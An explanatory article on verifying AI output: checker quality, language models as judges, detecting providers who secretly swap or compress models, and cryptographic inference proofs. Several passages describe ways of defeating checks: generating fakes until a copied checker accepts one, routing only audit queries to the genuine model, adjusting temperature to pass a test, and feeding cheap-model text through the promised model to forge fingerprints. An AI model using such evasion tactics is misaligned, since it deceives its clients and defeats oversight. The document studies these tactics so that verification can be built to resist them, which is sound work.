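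Wei also points out that preparation can create an asymmetry where none existed. With an answer key, checking a competition maths answer is trivial. Reading code to find mistakes is tedious, but a good set of tests can check any number of submissions quickly. Preparation helps only a little with a prompt like "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking but may omit a correct answer.

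The client's agent could write the tests itself. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how well that works. They gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as calling the right software tools, changing records in a simulated bank or fixing a bug, and asked each to write a program that accepts any valid solution and rejects the rest. They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and attempts to cheat.

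The checkers rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers did best overall, rejecting 95% of bad solutions and accepting 67% of good ones, and they let through 7% of the attacks. In one banking task, its checker allowed only a fixed list of operations. The list omitted a harmless query that the task permitted, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

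In the $10 example, honest workers lose money on average once a check rejects more than about 22% of good work, and every model in the study exceeded that rate. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, checkers that rejected every solution to their task accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections. A client could catch most of these errors by running the checker on one solution it knows to be good before hiring anyone. Professionally written checkers need testing as well. The researchers discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checkers were faulty, including 35 whose checkers counted skipped tests as passes.

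### When the worker chooses what to hand in

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the common intuition that checking is generally easier than doing. He argues that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than doing *when checking is easy*. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

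Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, replied that a client doesn't have to judge every possible program. A client who asks for a program that stops can reject one whose behaviour is unclear. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.000001 inches is hard to judge, but the client can ask for a taller one. He added that in everyday life, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

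Sending back whatever is unclear sacrifices some completeness to keep soundness, and it puts the burden of proof on the worker. Suppose a client wants a large number that is the product of exactly two primes. A worker can easily make one by multiplying two primes, but a client that receives only the product would have to factor it to check. If the client also requires the two primes, the check is easy. A good specification therefore requires the worker to include what it knows about how it made the result.

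Checking can be harder than doing only when a task has more than one acceptable answer. If a question has only one right answer, a client that can work it out can check any other answer by comparing the two. When many answers are acceptable, the worker can choose one that is easy to produce, but a general check has to handle all of them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) illustrates this with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A worker asked for two graphs with different structures can draw one with more lines than the other, but checking an arbitrary pair may require a far more detailed comparison.

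Wentworth's response was that the difficulty comes from an adversary. A check that works well on ordinary mistakes may fail against someone who searches for the one bad object that passes it. Suppose a client inspects 100 randomly chosen lines of a 10,000-line file. If carelessness has left 100 bad lines scattered through the file, the client finds at least one about 63% of the time. A saboteur who needs only one bad line escapes 99% of the time. A worker with a copy of the client's checker can do even better by producing easily made fakes until one passes, which takes about a thousand attempts if the checker wrongly accepts one fake in a thousand. This works against a fixed set of tests but not against Freivalds' check, because the random choice in that check is made after delivery.

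Christiano agreed that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. He proposed separating the search for flaws from their confirmation. Finding a hidden flaw is hard, but confirming it is usually easy once someone points it out, so a client can pay other agents to look for flaws. Debate between agents relies on the same idea. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had explained them. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice flaws that nobody can explain to them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano replied that in software, anyone who claims to have found a flaw can demonstrate it by using it to attack the system.

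Christiano's reply is enough for many ordinary jobs, because the client needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. In the $10 example, a check that catches one fake in five would deter cheating if the client checked every job and held a $25 stake. The reply isn't enough when one hidden flaw could cost more than any worker can deposit. Confirming reported flaws one at a time never proves that none remain, and proving that code has no flaw is as hard as proving that no schedule exists.

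### How well language models check

When no program can decide whether work is acceptable, a client may ask a language model to judge it. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the pooled attempts of all the systems ranked on Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, include a correct solution to 98.9% of the tasks. A client that could always recognise the correct attempt would therefore have a correct solution to nearly every task.

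Lu and colleagues tested how close models come to this, using 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the increase in accuracy from asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a worker is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 32 percentage points. Gains were larger for school and competition maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on factual knowledge, where judging a claim, about chemistry for example, takes much the same knowledge as making it.

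The choice of judge also mattered. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and models whose answers were more alike accepted each other's mistakes more often. A client should therefore pick a judge from a different model family than the worker's, which is difficult if the client doesn't know which model the worker runs.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that checking had a bigger advantage on factual questions, at least for facts that a model has partly learned. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and kept that ability longer when training moved on to other subjects. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. This is a serious weakness when a model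 has to check facts that change, such as prices or laws.

Real facts showed a similar pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of checking, because random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never produces the right score. The gap nearly disappeared for well-documented facts, which models could both recall and recognise. Models often could neither recall nor recognise lottery numbers, which few web pages record.

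In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps from 200 proofs that three leading models wrote for olympiad-level math problems, then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. GPT-5 reached 86.5% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect steps, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.3 70B reached 54%, because weak judges call nearly every step correct. Finding the first error was harder, and GPT-5's score fell to 71%.

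The paper concludes that checking is easier than solving, because the models graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this comparison is biased towards checking, since a judge that approved every step without reading it would agree with the experts on the same share of steps as the model had written correctly. The more useful finding for clients is that GPT-5 and two open models judged better when they reasoned for longer, while taking a majority vote among several quick verdicts barely helped the one model on which the researchers tried it.

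Models have more trouble finding errors than confirming them, much as Christiano's argument would predict. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models subtly wrong solutions to programming problems and asked for an input on which each solution would fail. The best models of early 2025 could solve up to half of the problems, but found failing inputs for fewer than 9% of the wrong solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models confirm errors in research-level proofs. It asked one open model to judge either a whole proof or one specific alleged error. The chance that the model ranked a good case above a bad one was 68% for whole proofs and 90% for specific alleged errors.

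Nie and colleagues built a system on this difference. One component goes through a proof in smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors, and another checks whether each one is real and serious. On a set of university competition problems, the system filtered out 70% of invalid proofs when set to reject no more than 5% of valid ones. Having the same model vote on whole proofs filtered out 38%. The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers gave it.

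Checking this thoroughly can take as much effort as doing the task, or more. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which several model-driven roles gather evidence for and against an agent's work. Using it to check work in progress made the whole job take about ten times as long, which puts G/V near 1/9 when measured in time. Such checking might still be worthwhile for a high-stakes decision, but a client who wanted to save effort would be better off doing the job itself.

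More capable models aren't necessarily easier to check either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether seven models' explanations of their answers helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger and more heavily trained models were right more often, but their explanations were no more helpful, and were sometimes less helpful when the answer was wrong.

### When AI makes plausible work cheap

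The proofs in *Hard2Verify* also show that checking can take longer than doing. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a proof. The experts spent over 500 hours on the 200 proofs, or about two and a half hours each, including trial runs and repeated reviews.

Organisations that accept work from anyone now face this problem on a large scale. One defence is to limit how much each person can submit. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has moderators who screen submissions, and it accepts at most two new papers per author per calendar month. Such a cap saves moderators' time, but it applies regardless of quality, so it also holds back a careful author with three good papers. It also doesn't reduce submissions from the many people who submit one paper each.

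The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019 and stopped altogether on 1 February 2026. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, records 81 genuine problems and more than $90,000 in rewards, or about $1,100 per problem. By July 2025, around 20% of that year's reports were obvious AI output and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) describes long, intimidating reports that a model produces in seconds and that take a knowledgeable developer much longer to dismiss.

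Curl's experience exposes a gap in Christiano's argument. Confirming a *correct* report of a flaw may well be easy, but the maintainers also had to refute about nineteen false reports for each real one. They caught the fakes, but this deterred nobody, because a rejected reporter had lost only the few seconds it took to generate the report. LWN lists the remedies Stenberg tried first. He required reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, who could return the next day under a new name. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Dwork and Naor had proposed their puzzles for the same problem with junk mail. A refundable deposit would serve a similar purpose here, though it would also put off some honest volunteers.

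The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect the same imbalance across the whole economy. Murray summarises their paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. The economists argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, so people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. They expect firms under competitive pressure to release work that nobody has fully checked, and output to grow faster than its real usefulness. In their view, using AI to check AI is a "tempting shortcut" because two systems that share assumptions can repeat each other's errors. Lu and colleagues' results on similar models support that worry, but also suggest that a sufficiently different model can help.

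Checking is scarce only where it takes human judgement. Software can test a conference schedule in three milliseconds, so checks of that kind won't run short. But the supply of expert checkers may shrink as demand for them grows. People learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and the economists cite research showing that employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%.

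## How can a client check that the promised model was run?

When judging the work takes too much effort, a client may settle for evidence that a capable model produced it. A worker that runs a model for others is a *provider*. Clients usually reach it through an *endpoint*, an internet address that accepts a prompt and returns text. They pay for a model by name, but the returned text doesn't show which model wrote it.

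### Why providers switch models, and how often they do

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, which must fit in the memory of the provider's chips. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 35, so the provider can run it on one 80-gigabyte chip instead of two. This compression, called *quantization*, can make the answers worse. A provider can save even more by running a smaller model, or by sending it only some of the requests, which is harder to notice. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may also slip hidden instructions into the prompt to serve other commercial goals.

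In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could generate text from the original models and compare it with the endpoints' text. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the text differed from the original model's by more than chance would explain. At some endpoints, it differed more than text from a different model would have.

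A mismatch can result from a provider's mistake as well as from cheating, and a client has reason to want both caught. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept its models from choosing the most likely words and went undetected for weeks.

Evidence of outright substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying where they get it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models at each of three popular services, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5's resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This is strong evidence of substitution but not proof, and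 the other 14 services may be better or worse.

A standard benchmark may not reveal that a service has substituted a different model. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% on graduate-level science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a client that tested only science would have seen almost no difference. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where the scores are 14.4% and 3.3%.

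### Replaying a sample

The most direct provenance check is *replay*, in which a verifier runs the promised model again on the same input and compares the results. Replaying everything would take as much work as the original job, but the verifier can reduce that work, for example by checking only a sample.

Chong and colleagues divide an output into k segments, of which a dishonest worker has tampered with f. Each of q validators picks r segments at random and re-runs them. A validator misses the tampering if all of its segments come from the k − f good ones. The chance of that is C(k − f, r) / C(k, r), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The validators choose independently, so the chance that at least one of them finds the tampering is

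P(detect) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q.

In their example, the worker has tampered with two of twenty segments, and ten validators check two segments each. A single validator misses the tampering with probability 153/190, or about 81%. All ten miss it about 11.5% of the time, so the group detects it about 88% of the time.

Each validator does little work, as the paper says, but ten validators with two segments each re-run twenty segments in total, which is as much work as producing the whole output. A single validator that re-ran all twenty would catch the tampering every time. The ten do worse because they choose independently and often pick the same segments, so on average they cover only 13 different ones. Assigning the segments could prevent overlap, but then one bribed validator could hide anything wrong in its segments.

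The timing test in the same paper also shows that the saving comes from sampling alone. Writing 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds (0.041 seconds per token), and checking 50 of them took 2.59 seconds (0.052 seconds per token). Checking therefore took about 28% longer per token than writing, and the reported 12.4-fold saving in total time came only from skipping the other 742 tokens.

Sampling works much better when the cheating is widespread. If a provider answers with the wrong model throughout, every segment is bad and a validator may need only one. Sampling also works well across a large number of outputs. If a provider falsifies a share s of its outputs and a verifier replays n of them at random, the verifier catches at least one fake with probability

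1 − (1 − s)^n.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this formula to inspectors who check claims about AI computing, for example under a treaty between rival states. If one output in a thousand is false, replaying 3,200 outputs exposes the provider 96% of the time, whether it has produced a million outputs or a billion. Cankaya estimates that this would take about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computing behind OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to models. The sample can show that the provider cheats, but a client with one important report still doesn't know whether that report is genuine.

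### Reading is faster than writing

The second saving comes from processing all the tokens together. When a model writes an answer, it has to generate tokens one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Most of the time goes into moving data. A verifier already has the finished text, so it can feed the prompt and answer into the model together and get the model's probabilities for every position in one pass.

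Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to five times as many tokens per second. Even the lower figure exceeds the ratio of 2.8 that the $10 example requires without a stake. Fast reading alone would therefore be enough in that example, even if the client checked whole answers, as long as the check missed nothing. A verifier that reads one answer in twenty this way does between a sixtieth and a hundredth of the provider's work.

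These figures apply only if the verifier can run the model. Many clients hire a provider because they don't have the hardware, so they would have to pay a third party to replay the work, which raises the verifier's dilemma again.

### Why honest runs differ

Replay is complicated because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given one prompt 1,000 times under this setting, produced 80 different answers.

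The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Running a language model means computing many long sums, which the chip splits into parts and adds in parallel. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software version and the *batch size* (the number of requests the server processes together). Different splits can give very slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

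When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of Nvidia chip and checked it on another, honest output failed the check. They conclude that workers and validators need identical hardware and software, which agents run by strangers will rarely have.

To keep small differences from compounding, a verifier can compute what the promised model would output at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. A token that differs because of rounding then counts as one mismatch, and the comparison continues from there. The verifier still has to decide how much mismatch to expect from an honest provider.

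### Fingerprints of the computation

The verifier can compare the model's intermediate results as well as its words. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them for each token. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider records the 128 largest activations and their positions once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the last-layer activations for those 32 tokens. The verifier then runs the promised model on the finished text in a single pass and compares the resulting activations with the record.

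TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects small values most. A computer stores each number as a power of two (the exponent) and a string of digits. The verifier rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

In the tests, honest runs on different chips and with different software differed in at most 28 exponents. When the provider used a different model, at least 125 exponents differed. Even adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests. The researchers chose the cut-offs after looking at the error statistics, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

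Compression is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed cut-offs miss such changes. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This shrinks each vector of thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. Activation-DiFR could detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, and it sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

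Neither fingerprint proves that the promised model wrote the text. A provider can have a cheap model write the answer, feed that answer to the promised model in one fast pass, and send the fingerprints from that pass, which will match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider gains nothing this way, because it still has to run the expensive model. But by their figures, reading takes a fifth to a third as much effort as writing. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the promised one, the provider's total cost is 30% to 43% of an honest provider's.

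### Sharing the random seed

To catch a provider that lets another model write the text, the verifier has to check how the provider chose each token. In most modern systems, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number called the *seed* determines all the random numbers. If the client sets the seed, the verifier can reproduce these numbers.

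Karvonen and colleagues build their main method, Token-DiFR, on this. For each position in the text, the verifier

1. computes the model's score ℓ(i) for every possible token i, given the prompt and the provider's text so far;
2. generates the random number g(i) for every token from the shared seed;
3. adds them up as z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i), where T is the *temperature*, a setting for how much chance should matter;
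4. finds the token v with the highest total, which is the one the verifier would have chosen;
5. calculates δ = z(v) − z(c), where c is the token in the provider's text.

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose T is 1 and the verifier's totals are 5.4 for "green", 5.3 for "blue" and 2.4 for "purple". If the provider wrote "blue", δ is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it wrote "purple", δ is 3.0, which an honest run is much less likely to produce. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

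With a shared seed, provider and verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The method separated a 4-bit model from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). Detecting a subtler change, 8-bit compression of the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model still produces the expected token more than 95% of the time.

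Short answers therefore have to be checked in batches, and a failed batch doesn't show which answer caused the failure. When the researchers accepted runs on a wider range of hardware as honest, the standard score also failed, for one model, to detect the smallest change, which was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The method works only if the provider lets clients set the seed and discloses how its software turns seeds into tokens. Clients can avoid both requirements by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, and Karvonen and colleagues spot-checked several Llama providers this way. But a dishonest provider could run the promised model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

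### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya questions whether the verifier needs to tolerate differences at all. On Nvidia chips with standard software, repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. The first four rarely change while a server is running. Batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes one whole number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results.

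The one exception involved *atomic operations*, in which parts of a sum are added in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found them only in software for certain compressed models, and one such model became reproducible when run with different software.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip, and its intermediate results for a small Qwen model matched the real ones exactly. This largely removes the hardware problem Chong and colleagues ran into, though an ordinary processor takes far longer. The provider can also commit to a fingerprint of just one late intermediate result, because nearly any change earlier in the computation would alter it.

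Exact replay allows no numerical error, so a dishonest provider has no tolerance to exploit, but the verifier can't speed up the check by processing the finished text in one pass. That adds numbers in a different order from writing the text token by token, so the bits won't match. The verifier has to repeat the generation step by step in a batch of the same size, and can save effort only by sampling. A client checking one valuable report may do better with Token-DiFR and its small tolerance, while exact replay is more attractive for an inspector with millions of records.

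Providers could also use software whose results don't depend on batch size. According to Cankaya, one early version slowed models by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports almost no slowdown for its V4 models.

### When the weights are secret

All forms of replay require the weights, settings and full prompt, including any instructions the provider added. A client with confidential documents would have to show them to any outside verifier it hires. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, only the developer and its partners have the weights, so an ordinary client can't replay their outputs. A cryptographic proof could in principle keep the weights secret, but most clients have to rely on statistical tests of the text.

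The test by Gao and colleagues compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the endpoint and one from a trusted source. It measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If A is the average agreement between pairs of answers, the distance between the reference set P and the endpoint's set Q is

D = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2 × A(P, Q).

If the same model produced both sets, answers from different sets agree about as often as answers within a set, and D is close to zero. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a typical case of compression or watermarking 77% of the time. An audit cost less than a dollar. The trusted source can be the developer's own endpoint, so the test also works for closed models.

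The test can flag honest providers, because they don't all run a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures, penalise repetition or add a standard instruction, and any of these can change the text. Some of the 11 mismatched endpoints from 2024 may therefore have been running the right weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to tolerate such choices, but with 200 requests, the adapted test failed to detect a provider that sent 10% of them to another model.

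Mei and colleagues' own method works because a provider's settings shift all answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few very odd ones. For each answer, they add up how much more surprising its tokens are to the promised model than expected, and divide by the standard deviation. They then adjust the assumed temperature until these scores average roughly zero, which cancels out most of the effect of the provider's settings. The endpoint fails if more answers still score above 3 than honest settings would produce, which in their experiments meant more than five to eight out of 200.

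In tests on 26 honest endpoints, the method wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model answered 10% of the requests, the method caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it almost never detected the substitution, even when the older release answered a quarter of 400 requests. The method also needs the promised model's weights, which users of closed models don't have.

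A simpler test needs only a trusted endpoint. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, prompted 165 models for random choices, such as a colour, a city or a number between 1 and 100. Models' choices are not truly random, and each model is biased differently. When prompted in English for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. The full test has ten questions in four languages. With the cut-off set to make the two error rates equal, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 one-word answers had an error rate of 10.6%.

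Those rates are probably optimistic for a real audit. Bruckner calculated them by splitting each model's answers in half and comparing the halves, whereas a client would compare two different companies' servers. With different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Most of the impostors were also unrelated models, while a provider that wants to save money might choose a smaller model from the same family as the promised one. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, so the test doesn't cover them.

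Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and flagged ten pairs as suspiciously different because they were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of distinct models. The paper overstates this result when it describes the ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are. Bruckner acknowledges that an updated version or openly declared compression could explain some of them.

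Zhang and colleagues evaluated two tests on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones ran a different model from the one promised. The tests were Gao and colleagues' test and LLMmap, a tool that sends specially designed questions and matches the answers against a database of known models.

| Test | What the client needs | Honest endpoints rejected | Substitutes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
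| LLMmap, measured by Zhang and colleagues | A database of known models' answers | 3% | 5% |
| Gao and colleagues, measured by Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted source | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Mei and colleagues, 10% of 200 requests substituted | The model's weights | At most 6.9% | 1% in the median setting, 100% in the worst |
| Bruckner, full test | Answers from a trusted endpoint | 7.3% | 7.3% |

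The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests had to detect different substitutes and only Mei and colleagues looked for a provider that cheats on only some requests. Error rates of this size are acceptable for choosing between providers, but a provider could reasonably object to losing a deposit because of a test with a 3% false-alarm rate.

A provider that knows about these tests can also pass them all more easily. It could recognise the audit questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner proposes to keep rewording the questions but leaves testing this to future work. Mei and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which should be harder to spot. A provider can also adjust its output to pass a test. Karvonen and colleagues changed the temperature of a compressed model until its text was, on average, as predictable as the original's. A test of average predictability then did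 little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression. Because a provider can switch models after passing, the client has to keep testing.

### The right model can still be wrong

A genuine model may still perform badly when accessed through some providers. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a client that checked only the model's identity would have accepted all three. But through these resellers, the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own endpoint. The researchers couldn't establish why.

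Replaying the request with the full prompt and settings might have exposed that problem, but it can't correct the model's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked the official DeepSeek-Chat endpoint the same legal question three times and got one right answer and two wrong ones. All three answers came from the promised model, so a perfect provenance check would accept them all.

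## Can a cryptographic proof replace re-running the model?

A verifier needs the model's weights to replay an answer. Clients of closed models don't have them, and the statistical tests they can use instead misjudge several providers in every hundred. A cryptographic proof avoids both problems. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights, run on this prompt with this random seed, give this answer. Anyone can check the proof, even months later, without a copy of the model.

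A *zero-knowledge proof* reveals nothing about the weights beyond the claim it proves, so the developer of a closed model can use one too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what such proofs could expose: a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user.

### Turning a model into equations

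The provider can commit to the weights with a *Merkle tree*. It hashes the weights in blocks, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. That hash is the commitment. To *open* the commitment at one block, the provider sends the block and the hashes the verifier needs to recompute the path to the top. With a million blocks, the provider needs to send only twenty hashes along with the block.

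Next, the provider writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, modulo a large prime. Ordinary models don't fit this form, because they use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of addition. The provider therefore replaces the model with an integer version that has fixed rounding rules, which changes its answers slightly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built an integer version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. On a standard test text, its most likely next token matched the 16-bit original's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit compression. On MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, it scored 81.8% instead of 83.2%. The provider has to serve this slightly weaker version, because a proof about it doesn't cover text from the original.

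### Proving a long sum in a few rounds

Most of the equations are long sums of products, and checking them one by one would repeat the whole computation. The *sumcheck protocol*, published by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992, checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds.

Suppose one step of the model multiplies the inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8 by the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the provider claims that the products add up to 70. We can number the four positions in binary, with digits (x₁, x₂) equal to (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Then w = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives the weights, and a = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives the inputs. The provider has to show that g = w × a adds up to 70 over the four positions.

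1. The provider adds up g over x₂ only and sends the result, s₁(x₁) = 8x₁² + 28x₁ + 17. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x₁, say 3, and computes s₁(3) = 173. The provider must now show that g(3,0) + g(3,1) = 173.
3. The provider sends s₂(x₂) = g(3, x₂) = x₂² + 18x₂ + 77. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173.
4. The verifier picks a random value for x₂, say 5, and computes s₂(5) = 192. The provider opens its commitments to show that w(3,5) = 12 and a(3,5) = 16. Their product is 192, so the verifier accepts.

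A provider that claims 71 has to send a different first polynomial, such as 8x₁² + 29x₁ + 17, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71. At x₁ = 3 this gives 176 instead of 173, so the provider has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the end, its numbers won't match the committed weights unless the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial equals the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and the verifier in Sable picks from about 2^124 numbers.

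A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In a real model, the inputs to one layer are the outputs of the previous layer, so the value a(3,5) becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works this way from the answer back to the prompt.

### Looking up the rest in a table

Some steps, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the provider and verifier agree on a table of all valid input–output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable needs 108 billion such lookups for a single 4,096-token request, so it has to check them together.

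Suppose each pair is encoded as one number, the table contains 3, 5 and 7, and the computation used 3, 3 and 7. The provider declares how often it used each entry. The verifier picks a random r, and the provider proves that

1/(r − 3) + 1/(r − 3) + 1/(r − 7) = 2/(r − 3) + 0/(r − 5) + 1/(r − 7).

If the computation had used a 6, the left side would contain 1/(r − 6). No set of counts on the right can produce that term, so the two sides would differ for almost every r. Both sides are sums, so the sumcheck protocol can handle them. However, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, the terms for a forbidden value used exactly p times add up to zero, and the check would miss it. Sable uses a prime of about two billion and avoids this problem by splitting the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, or about one billion.

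In practice, the provider and verifier don't need to exchange messages. The provider derives each "random" pick by hashing everything it has committed to and sent so far, so it can't know the pick before it has fixed its message. The result is a single file that anyone can check. But a dishonest provider can privately change a message and hash again, as many times as its computing power allows.

### Quick to check, slow to prove

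*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), a survey of proof overhead, reports that a client can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds and that the bottleneck is the provider's work of generating it.

Manufacturers design AI chips for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but cryptographic proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

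| System | What it proves | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of Llama 2 13B over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Every token of a text by GPT-2 (124 million weights) or Gemma 3 (270 million) | CPU server | 0.34 s or 0.70 s per token |
| FlashProve (2026) | The next token of Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, 16 billion used per token) after 1,024 tokens, for 24 requests at once | One H100 GPU | 223 s, or 9.3 s per request |
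| Sable (2026) | A 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, including 16 generated tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |

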